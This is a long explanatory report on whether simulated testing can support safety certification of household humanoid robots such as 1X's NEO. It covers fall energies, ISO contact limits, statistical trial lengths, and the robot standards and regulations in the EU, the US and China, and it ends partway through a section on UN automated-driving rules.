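# Can simulation evidence certify the safety of household humanoid robots?

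## What it means to certify a household humanoid by simulation

A household humanoid is a roughly human-shaped robot sold to do many kinds of chores in private homes, such as folding laundry, loading a dishwasher or carrying things from room to room. Makers train and test these robots largely in simulation, by running their software in a computer model of the world. The robots are heavy and fast enough to hurt people, and the first buyers have already put down deposits, so someone has to decide whether they are safe to sell. A certificate is a statement by an accountable body that a product meets stated safety requirements under stated conditions. Can simulation results support one for a household humanoid?

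### The robot and who controls it

NEO, from the Californian company 1X, is among the best-known household humanoids. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, it stands 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), walks at 1.4 metres a second and can run at 6.2. It can lift 154 pounds and carry 55. It has two fisheye cameras, four microphones and motion sensors in its limbs. A soft polymer lattice covers the body, and tendons drive the joints. 1X's figures add up to 75 separate directions of movement, 44 of them in the hands.

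A walking humanoid may fall if it loses power, a hazard that a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have. The humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning that it needs continuous powered control to stay upright. Cutting the power is the obvious emergency measure for a factory arm, but it could cause an accident if a humanoid is carrying a pan of hot water.

The robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns what it senses and the instructions it receives into movements. *Introducing Helix 02*, from Figure, another Californian maker, describes one in unusual detail. The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken request. The middle layer takes in camera images, fingertip touch and joint readings, and sets a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. This bottom layer is a neural network with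 10 million learned numbers, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A patient assessor could read the old code and dispute it line by line, but nobody can do that with the network, so a safety argument has to rest far more on observing what the robot does.

A person often controls NEO's movements. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offers owners scheduled sessions in which a "1X Expert" remotely guides the robot through chores it does not know. Sacra, an investment research firm, expected remote operators to do most of the work in the near term. Owners can also pilot the robot themselves with a virtual-reality headset. Any test of the policy alone therefore leaves out the remote operator and the network connection. The policy will also change, since 1X promises new abilities with each software update, so certifying one version provides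 little evidence that the next is safe.

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month on a subscription that starts later. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), posted on 30 April, reports that buyers claimed the first year's production of 10,000 robots in five days. Those buyers were still waiting at the time, and some would get their robot in 2026 and others later. The robots then leaving the factory went first to 1X's own staff for testing in homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. In October the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, announced that humanoids had finally reached people's flats, with the awkward catch that an operator in a headset runs NEO.

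Few others have got that far. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, from August 2026, covers a pilot in San Francisco where Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour and has opened the service to 1,000 households. Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's data on human behaviour. That is a large gain in capability, but completion rates don't measure safety, because a robot can fail to fold a towel without hurting anybody, or make a bed perfectly after nearly stepping on a pet.

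Estimates of how many humanoids companies sold in 2025 range from about 7,000 to nearly 18,000, depending on who counts and what they count. Omdia expected shipments of about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) reports around 16,000 installations. IDC's total was close to 18,000, but it included semi-human designs (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's own association, reported about 7,000, counting only machines taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional work (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

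Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, put the number of humanoids doing useful work in the low thousands, out of some 20,000 installed. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) adds that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, about 19% to service and guidance roles, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses (Counterpoint Research, 2026). That leaves at most about 3%, fewer than 700, for every other use, including private homes. Makers of household humanoids therefore have almost no record of ordinary use to show an assessor, unlike carmakers seeking approval for automated vehicles, who can draw on years of driving. This is much of the reason simulation matters so much for household humanoids.

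### How a simulated test runs

Suppose engineers want to know what happens when the robot unloads a dishwasher and a toddler crawls up behind it. They first write a scenario, which is a description of the events, and build the scene for it. They set the shape and mass of every plate, the friction of the floor, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the toddler's path.

The simulator then computes what the robot's sensors would register at that instant, including the camera images, and passes it to the policy. Ideally this is the same software that runs on the real robot. The policy returns target positions for the joints, and a controller converts them into motor torques. Next the simulator works out the motion. In a physics simulator, which computes motion and contact from equations, the central equation looks like this:

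M(q) · a + c(q, v) = τ + Jᵀ f

q is the position of all the joints, v their velocity and a their acceleration. M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, c combines the effects of gravity and the robot's current motion, and τ is the set of motor torques. In the last term, f is the set of contact forces, such as those between the floor and a foot or a forearm and a toddler, and J converts them into their effect on each joint. The simulator also limits friction, the sideways force at a contact, to at most the pressing force multiplied by a friction coefficient. It solves for a, uses it to update v and q over a very short time step, and repeats with new sensor readings.

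This loop runs many times in a single task. Figure's robot took four minutes and 61 separate actions to unload and reload a dishwasher, and in that time its bottom layer alone issued about 240,000 rounds of commands. If the simulated floor has slightly too much friction, that error has many chances to change the outcome.

When the run ends, a scoring program records whether the robot finished, whether it fell, whether it touched the child, and with what force. The engineers repeat the test many times with different plates, lighting and crawling paths. If k of n runs end in harm, k/n estimates how often harm would occur in the simulated kitchens, under the simulator's physics. Applying that estimate to real kitchens requires a separate argument.

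A world model replaces the equations with a learned model that predicts, often as video, what will happen after the robot acts. It can start from a photograph of a real room and attempt to simulate things that are hard to write equations for, like a wet dishcloth. The drawback for an assessor is that the model contains no friction coefficient that a technician could check against a real floor. Predicted video may also show a forearm hitting a child's head without giving the force, which an injury limit refers to. Sacra describes 1X as testing policies in its world model before real use, and *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, lists 1X among the companies whose robots derive their actions from a world model. If a maker used the same model to derive a robot's actions and to test them, an error in the model could go unnoticed. For example,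 if the model wrongly predicted that a glass stays put when an elbow brushes it, the robot would not take care to avoid the glass, and the test would not catch the mistake.

### Training is not evidence

Most simulation in robotics is used to train the policy. Figure trained its balance layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then ran it on real robots. The training made heavy use of domain randomisation, in which engineers vary properties such as mass and friction between environments so that the policy learns to cope with a range of physical conditions, ideally including those of the real world.

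Simulation is harder to rely on as safety evidence than as a training tool because its errors are harder to detect. When a simulator error in training makes the real robot stumble, engineers see the problem and fix it. In a safety test, the simulated result replaces the real trial, so an error may go unnoticed. A simulator's success in training therefore does not show that it can support a certificate. Using the same simulator for both makes the problem worse, since the policy may have adapted to that simulator's peculiarities.

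Rivière and Denain describe how Toyota Research Institute researchers used simulation as evidence when comparing one broadly pretrained model with specialist models trained on single tasks. Over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. A biased simulator can still support a comparison like this if the bias affects both sides about equally. But certification requires an absolute estimate of how often a particular robot will injure someone in the homes where it is used, and simulator bias would directly distort that estimate.

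### Certificates, standards and safety cases

A standard is a published set of requirements and test methods, drafted by committees of engineers, companies and public authorities under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO does not issue certificates. Testing and certification companies, such as the German TÜV organisations, or public authorities do so after examining a product against the requirements. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed and permitted to work. For a home robot, that might mean level indoor floors and no stairs, so the certificate would not cover use on stairs.

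A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and an independent assessor or regulator looks for flaws in it. The top claim might be that the robot will not seriously injure a child while working in a kitchen. Narrower claims about detecting children, limiting arm speed and falling support that claim, and each needs evidence from tests, calculations or experience. Simulation can supply some of this evidence. It can also help show that a robot meets a standard, if the standard specifies a simulated test and the criteria for passing it.

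Certification differs from 1X's launch announcement, which called NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth". That claim specifies no requirement or conditions, and it comes from the company that sells the robot. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* is stricter. It defines safety as a statistical calculation of the risk of human injury, which third parties must validate, and says a robot that works 95% of the time is nowhere near good enough for a home. It also calls for shared standards in place of "the opinion of a private company". Agility sells humanoids to warehouses, so it has a commercial interest in homes having to wait. Still, it admits that its own robots fall and that this is tolerable only behind barriers. The standard it helped to draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi,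 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most addressed physical safety, while standards got much less attention.

### The case for simulation and the case against

The case for simulation is mostly that it can cover far more hours than real-world testing. If a dangerous coincidence arises once in 10,000 hours of housework, one real robot working day and night would need more than a year to encounter it. Figure's 200,000 parallel environments, running at real-time speed, would get through 10,000 hours in three minutes, although simulating a full kitchen with camera images takes far more computing than simulating a balance exercise. Nvidia promotes its robot simulator, Isaac Sim, for testing as well as training, and 1X uses its world model for both. Agility, despite its caution, stresses that a humanoid faces vastly more situations than a car does, and it learns from simulations alongside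 its real deployments. Two further arguments seem stronger to me.

Nobody may put a real toddler behind an unproven robot, so some dangers can be tested only with a simulated child or a crash-test dummy. The maker can also rerun every simulated test overnight after changing the robot's policy, faster than any fleet of robots could repeat the tests in real kitchens.

Sceptics answer that a simulation tests only what its designers put into it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, warned in 1992 that programs that work well on simulated robots were almost certain to fail on real ones. Figure's balance layer shows that this was too sweeping, but the worry about what simulations leave out has held up better. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises the views of Erikk Cass of the data company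 iMerit, who points to homes full of children, pets, clutter, shifting light and half-hidden objects. Cass holds that trust has to come from a continuous loop in which real failures feed back into the robot's training, and puts humanoids about a decade behind automated cars in building one. Cass is mainly criticising polished demonstration videos, which show only what a robot does in good conditions, and iMerit has a commercial interest in the argument. But the objection also applies to simulation. If the designers of a simulated kitchen never put a toy on the floor, even a million runs will not show how the robot handles one.

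The number of simulated runs cannot settle whether a robot is safe, so an assessor has to ask three questions about any simulated test. The first is whether the testers chose the right conditions. The share of relevant conditions that the tests represent is called coverage. The second is whether the simulator matches reality in those conditions. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap, and a simulator has credibility when somebody has shown it to be accurate enough for the decision that rests on it. Testers can check this with paired trials, in which they run the same situation in reality and in simulation and compare the results. The most worrying result is a missed failure, where the real robot fails but the simulator predicted no trouble. The third question is what the tests missed altogether. Some residual risk remains after every protective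 measure and every test, including the risk from situations that nobody thought of.

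## Stating the safety claim: which harms, and how rare they must be

No test can refute the claim that a robot is safe, because the claim leaves open what would count as a failure. A testable claim specifies the harm, how severe it must be to count, how often it may happen, and under what conditions. For example, a developer might claim that in homes without stairs, a robot doing the chores on a published list and running a named software version seriously injures someone less than once per million hours of operation. Each part of that claim needs to be justified, starting with the choice of harms.

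### The harms to count

Most of the harms a household humanoid could do to people fit into five groups. It can fall on someone. It can strike or crush them, for instance by closing a drawer on a child's fingers. It can drop or misuse something hot, sharp or toxic. It can start a fire or a flood, perhaps by leaving a tea towel on the hob or a tap running. It can fail to help someone who relies on it, such as an old man who has slipped in the bathroom and needs it to fetch the phone.

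The nearest thing to a count of such events comes from industry. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events between humanoids and people from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Of these, 14% were falls onto a person, 29% were strikes by an arm, torso or leg or crushing during a handover, and 16% were dropped objects or harm from tools. Most of the other categories describe causes, such as a misread scene or a power fault. These percentages can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of operation the collection covers. Wen's categories also include no fires, floods or people left without help, which is unsurprising because the events come from assembly, logistics and similar work.

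The missing harms are also hard to assess in simulation. A tea towel may catch fire ten minutes after the robot has left the kitchen, but a simulated run that ends when the dishes are done would count as a success. Leaving someone unaided involves no contact, so checking force limits cannot detect it. Its rate also makes more sense per call for help than per hour.

Whether a dropped or misused object does harm depends mostly on the object. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference in 2016 whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard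 for industrial robots, and finds that the new one drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now be collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, its task and the object it handles. By the same logic, a safety claim for a household humanoid is incomplete unless it lists the chores it covers, because evidence that the robot carries cushions safely doesn't show that it handles kitchen knives safely.

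### Why an emergency stop can cause the injury

A humanoid may fall when it loses power, and locking its joints, as a factory arm does, would not reliably keep it upright. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, explain that engineers have to assume a frozen pose will tip over. The robot may have been in the middle of a step, for instance. The average humanoid in their survey weighs 66 kg, more than twice as much as NEO, and could trap a pet, a toddler or an old person underneath.

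Agility Robotics created a new hazard when it added an external safety controller to an early version of its robot, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the robot then fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety computer inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting its power.

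A controlled halt needs working motors, a charged battery and a functioning balance program for another second or so. If one of those has failed, the robot may have no safe way to stop. There is also little time to detect a problem, because in the falls Wen describes, about 1.2 seconds passed between the first slip of the foot and the body's sideways shift. The safety claim for an emergency stop therefore has to cover where the robot ends up and whom it touches as it falls, as well as how quickly the motors lose power.

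The usual measure of machine safety, dangerous component failures per hour, also suits instability poorly. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid can fall with nothing broken, because its balance program did not compensate well enough for a slippery floor. They suggest measuring how often a behaviour succeeds in given conditions. An hourly injury rate is still useful as the top-level claim, but the evidence for it will mostly be success rates, such as how often the robot recovers its balance after a child bumps its leg.

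### What a falling robot delivers

The energy a fall releases is the robot's mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a robot of NEO's weight whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m:

E = m · g · h = 30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 265 J

At its walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the same robot has about 29 J of kinetic energy, so falling on someone involves nine times the energy of walking into them. A 66 kg humanoid falling the same distance would release about 580 J.

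The most widely used limits for contact between robots and people come from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe how ISO's experts derived them. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 body parts of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The experts combined those readings with earlier recommendations from German accident insurers to set a maximum force for each body region. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because people tolerate a knock better than a sustained push. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the limits unchanged.

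To turn a force into a limit on the robot's motion, the specification treats human tissue as a spring of stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores this much energy:

U = F² / 2k

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N and a stiffness of 25 N/mm for the chest. Doubling the force limit for a brief impact gives an energy limit of 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J. The fall releases roughly 170 times as much energy.

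That ratio overstates the danger for several reasons. The limit marks the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. A falling robot seldom delivers all its energy to one person's chest, because the floor and the robot's own body absorb some of it. Zanella and colleagues add that the tabulated forces assume a contact patch of no more than a square centimetre, and argue that a larger patch justifies a higher force limit. That argument could apply to a soft, broad torso like NEO's, but not to a hard elbow or a carried pan.

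Even so, the limits are hard to meet. Zanella and colleagues give the highest permissible speed at impact as

v = F / √(kμ), where μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here m_R and m_H are the parts of the robot's and the human's mass that take part in the collision. The specification's shortcut for m_R is half the robot's moving mass plus whatever it carries, which is 15 kg for an empty-handed NEO, and it sets m_H for the chest at 40 kg. The result is about 0.54 m/s, well under half of NEO's walking speed. Padding raises the figure by making the contact softer. But the formula assumes that the person can recoil, which someone lying on the floor cannot do. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's formula does not cover this clamped case. Then all of the robot's energy can go into the tissue, and the robot may stay on top of the person. NEO weighs 294 N, about twice the limit for sustained pressure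 on the chest.

Makers do test padding in falls, though often to protect the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, a 2026 study, reports that a humanoid called PM01 went through more than thirty falls and recoveries without visible damage while wearing soft protectors. The protectors reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. That is a good result for the robot, but 10 megapascals is 1,000 N per square centimetre, the pressure Zanella and colleagues give for a needle. A safety claim needs the same experiment with an instrumented dummy under the robot.

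### Whom the limits leave out

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, but a home robot will also meet toddlers, pregnant women and frail older people. ISO wrote its limits for workplaces. The specification applies only to industrial robots, though ISO says its principles may be useful elsewhere (ISO, 2016). The successor text excludes household products and any situation in which the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025).

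The best evidence on children comes from crash tests. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility robot into dummies at up to 3.1 m/s. Without a passenger, the robot weighed 60 kg and carried about 288 J at top speed, close to the energy of a falling NEO. When it hit the chest of a 15 kg dummy, the size of a child aged three to five, the estimated probability of serious injury was 32%. With a passenger, at 133 kg, it was 51%. A serious injury is level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). A falling robot could do more harm than these figures suggest, because the dummy could fly backwards and a child on the floor beneath the robot can't. A soft cover, which the test robot lacked, could reduce the harm. Paez-Granados and Billard also warn that valid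 injury data for young children are scarce.

Their tests at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest from the collision. But when the child dummy fell afterward, its head hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the robot's speed made little difference. A contact-force limit doesn't account for injuries from falls, so a robot that brushes gently against a toddler or an unsteady 85-year-old can meet the limit and still put them in hospital.

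Older people's bones also break more easily. Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that men over 70 have 1.68 times the usual risk of a broken shin in such a collision, and women over 70 have 1.89 times. The uncertainty is large because much of the evidence comes from tests on donated bodies, and *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that such tests on older adults produce overly wide margins of error. ISO is drafting new limits for contact between people and machinery in general, but its draft report, *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers the body only up to the shoulders, which leaves out the head, the most important part to protect for a crawling child. ISO has not published the draft and has sent it back to committee.

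Another choice is whether to forbid pain or only injury. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), describes limits based on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk assessment. A claim for a home could sensibly use the stricter pain limit for bumps that will happen every week, and state a maximum rate for the rare events that cause real injury.

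### How rare is rare enough

Cars have a usable benchmark because the authorities count crashes and estimate how far people drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, gives the 2013 rates for US drivers as 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, the average speed the report assumes for test cars, that is about 19 reported injuries and 0.27 deaths per million hours.

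Home injuries lack a comparable denominator. Hospitals can count scalds, but calculating a rate also requires the number of hours people spent cooking, which hospitals do not record. Time-use surveys could roughly estimate those hours, but they would not show how many children were in the kitchen at the time.

The safety claim could instead be that the robot is as safe as a human helper, but that comparison is hard to make. Injury data for helpers are incomplete because a cleaner who bruises a child or drops a knife rarely files a report. The data also omit the harm a helper prevents, for example by smelling gas or grabbing a toddler on the stairs. Owners may give the robot different jobs than they would give a cleaner. Many buyers have no helper, so the robot would replace their own work and move part of the risk from an adult who chose to carry the hot pan to anyone nearby.

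Without a measured benchmark, this report uses an illustrative rate of one serious injury per million robot-hours, where "serious" means level 3 or above on the injury scale. No regulator has set this rate. It lies between the driving figures for reported injuries and for deaths. It also matches a familiar number in machine safety. Prather and Keller note that ISO 10218 requires performance level d for the most critical safety functions of industrial robots, and the upper limit of that level is one dangerous failure per million hours. But that limit applies to failures of a safety function, most of which injure nobody.

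The target is fairly lenient. If the 10,000 robots that 1X plans to build in its first year each worked eight hours a day, they would log about 29 million hours a year. The target would allow 29 serious injuries in that time, or one for every 340 households, and many parents would refuse that risk. The definition of a serious injury is also lenient, because it excludes a broken shin, which counts as moderate (level 2). A broken shin can leave a frail person unable to keep living at home, so a maker selling to older people should state a second target for moderate injuries.

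The target also has to cover all five groups of harm together. Suppose falls alone caused all the harm it allows, somebody is within reach in one fall out of ten, and one in three of those people is seriously injured, about the proportion in the child crash test. The robot could then fall no more than once in 33,000 hours, or once in 11 years of eight-hour days. All of these inputs except the target are guesses, but breaking the claim up like this is useful because a maker can measure how often the robot falls without hurting anybody.

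### Three million hours without a failure

How long would a fleet have to run without a serious injury before its maker could claim the target? If injuries happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The larger λ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

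e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Under the statistical rule of three, if a robot runs for N hours without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/N per hour at 95% confidence. This means that a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes no more than one serious injury per million hours takes about 3 million hours without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the trial would take 87 days, and at 99% it would take 576. One serious injury during the trial would raise the requirement at 95% confidence to about 4.7 million hours. The injury wouldn't prove that the robot misses the target, but the maker would need more evidence to show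 that it meets it.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument famous for cars. They calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. That is 11 million hours of driving in total, so the illustrative target for robots is easier to demonstrate, mainly because it concerns serious injuries instead of deaths.

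They also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the rate itself, rather than show that it lies below some limit. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, which for road deaths meant 8.8 billion miles. For a robot that causes exactly one serious injury per million hours, it would mean 96 million hours, or 33 years for the same 1,000 robots, and about 96 people would be seriously injured during the test.

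Real trials are much better at showing that a robot misses the safety target than at showing that it meets it. A robot ten times worse than the target would injure somebody every 100,000 hours on average, and the fleet of 1,000 would reach that many hours in less than two weeks. A short trial in real homes is therefore worth running, and a serious injury in its first days would be strong evidence against the claim. A first month without a serious injury would rule out only very dangerous robots.

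The calculation holds only if the robot and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, makes this point about cars in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list. Household humanoids meet neither condition. Their makers release new software, and a thousand hours in the flats of 1X's own employees, with a remote operator doing much of the work, are weak evidence about an autonomous robot in a family with small children.

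A software change may therefore restart the count. If the maker updated the policy every month, 1,000 robots could collect only about 240,000 hours on each version. Even if no serious injuries occurred, the maker could then conclude only that the rate was below 12.5 per million hours, far short of the target. The maker can argue that most of the old evidence still applies. That would be reasonable for a new voice menu but much harder to defend for a retrained policy, because changing the network to improve one chore can alter its behaviour in others.

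Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that automated cars were safe enough, and that developers would need other methods, which might still leave uncertainty. Simulation is the obvious candidate for robots. The rule of three also applies to simulated hours, but the resulting bound holds only for the simulated robot.

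## What the rules for robots and for cars accept as evidence

Simulated hours can support a certificate only if the body that issues it accepts them as evidence, which depends on standards and laws. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Laws are binding but often state only broad goals, and regulators look to standards for the detail. In the EU, for instance, authorities presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows a standard the EU has formally cited for that requirement.

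### The standard for robots in homes

The published standard that best fits a household humanoid is ISO 13482:2014, which sets safety requirements for "personal care robots". It follows the usual order of machine safety, in which the maker identifies the hazards, removes those it can by design, guards against the rest, warns users about any that remain, and checks that each measure works.

The tests are in a companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, which ISO (2020) published as guidance. It describes physical trials, and none of the listed methods is a computer simulation. Testers simulate human presence with dummies. They collide robots with test apparatus, run them over slopes, steps and gaps, measure how far from an obstacle they stop, and cut the link to a wireless controller. Cutting the link would be a useful test for NEO, since remote operators often guide it.

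ISO doesn't rule simulation out, though. The maker chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, which can also justify tests that the document does not contain. A maker could therefore submit 10,000 simulated falls and an assessor could accept them, but the document gives no criteria for deciding whether the simulation was good enough.

The physical tests have gaps too. The clause on autonomous decisions takes up about a page and describes only one test, which checks whether the robot identifies objects correctly. A robot that recognises a toddler may still fail to avoid her. The default test floor has a friction coefficient of 0.75 to 1.0, which gives good grip, although a separate test covers slippery surfaces. ISO also warns that nobody had evaluated the methods broadly when it published them. Too few laboratories could run the tests for a formal round robin,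 in which several laboratories test the same product and compare results. This also weakens simulation evidence, because an engineer who checks a simulator against a physical test needs to know that another laboratory would get the same physical result.

ISO has been revising the standard for years. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that ISO members voted on in late 2024, no longer covers robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. ISO registered a final draft for approval on 24 July 2025. The new edition was still unpublished on 21 September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a compliance guide written for the French trade publication Robot Magazine. Until ISO publishes it, the 2014 text remains the one to certify against.

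The draft covers more humanoid hazards than the test methods do. It has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying a load and after a collision, as well as on power failure and stability control. Most hazards have their own short section on verification. Simulation does not appear in any heading, and the general clause on verification and validation is about a page long.

The draft also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's advertised running speed of 6.2 metres a second is about 22 km/h, so 1X would have to cap the speed for the standard to apply. An assessor would then need evidence that the cap works.

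### The standard for robots that fall

Another ISO committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), covers dynamically stable robots on legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots in other places, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. The committee was still reviewing the draft in mid-2026, and in September Le Fil Robotique found no publication date.

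ISO 25785-1, the standard written around the hazard of falling, excludes homes, and the standard that covers homes must also apply to stationary and wearable robots. Once ISO 25785-1 is final, a maker could borrow its fall requirements, but would have to argue separately that the robot is safe around children and sleeping adults, whom factories keep out.

A standard test of walking ability is closer to publication. Part 5 of ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* describes how to measure the locomotion of legged robots, and ISO registered its final draft in February 2026. The draft's scope states that it is not for verifying safety requirements. A good score could help a buyer compare two robots, but a certifier should not treat it as proof that either is safe.

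The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the safety standards for washing machines and other appliances, is also drafting one for household robots, IEC 63682. BSI, the British standards body, listed the draft on 23 January in *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). It may matter more to makers than ISO 25785-1 because it covers homes. For now, it adds an appliance committee to a field where ISO's robot specialists have mostly worked alone.

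### Who checks a household robot before it is sold

1X plans its first private deliveries in the United States, where no federal authority approves household robots before they go on sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards, and makers must certify that they meet any that apply, but the Commission has none written for household humanoids. The Act also requires independent laboratories to test products intended mainly for children aged 12 or under. This requirement doesn't cover a household robot intended for adults, even if young children live in the home.

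A company's main duty comes after the sale, when it must tell the Commission within 24 hours of learning that its product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Simulation results could then serve as the maker's defence or as evidence that it knew of the problem. Before the sale, a maker can decide how much simulation to use, if any. It may still want a certificate from a private testing company, since retailers and insurers can ask for one.

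The EU's new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Most makers assess their own machines under it. They carry out a risk assessment, compile a technical file with their calculations and test reports, declare that the machine conforms, and attach the CE mark. The file can include simulated results, but the Regulation sets no criteria for when a simulation may replace a physical test.

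A short list of products needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. One entry covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It is debatable whether a household humanoid meets that description. 1X might argue that a network doesn't evolve if the company fixes it before delivery and changes it only through updates. A maker could also give the safety function to a conventional controller that limits speed and force. It could then treat the learned policy as ordinary software, even though that policy keeps the robot from falling on people.

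The Regulation might not apply to household robots. It exempts household appliances intended for domestic use as far as the EU's laws on low-voltage and radio equipment cover them, and those laws let the maker assess safety itself. A Wi-Fi-connected robot that folds towels might be exempt. However, ISO seems to expect machinery law to cover service robots, because its draft includes an annex relating the standard to the new Regulation. A maker planning to sell in Europe should ask the authorities which law applies before designing a test programme, since the answer may decide whether anyone outside the company has to review the results.

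The classification also affects how the AI Act applies, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law requires an outside body to assess. Makers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which is close to what a statistical safety claim needs. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside simulated environments, but it has no criteria for trusting a simulator. Le Fil Robotique points out that changes to the AI Act's timetable have not delayed the Machinery Regulation. The regulation will therefore apply before any harmonised standard fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid.

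China is moving towards detailed standards faster. Its industry ministry published a draft guideline in August that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover test and evaluation methods, capability grading and safety governance, among other things, and the ministry wants over 200 companies to promote and apply them. The workplace-specific requirements that Xinhua describes are for factories, and its report does not mention simulation. The plan gives assessors nothing to apply yet, but Chinese regulators could use it to decide early how simulated tests should count.

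### What the UN rules ask of carmakers

Regulators began work on rules for automated cars before rules for household humanoids. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, which have the same technical basis but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

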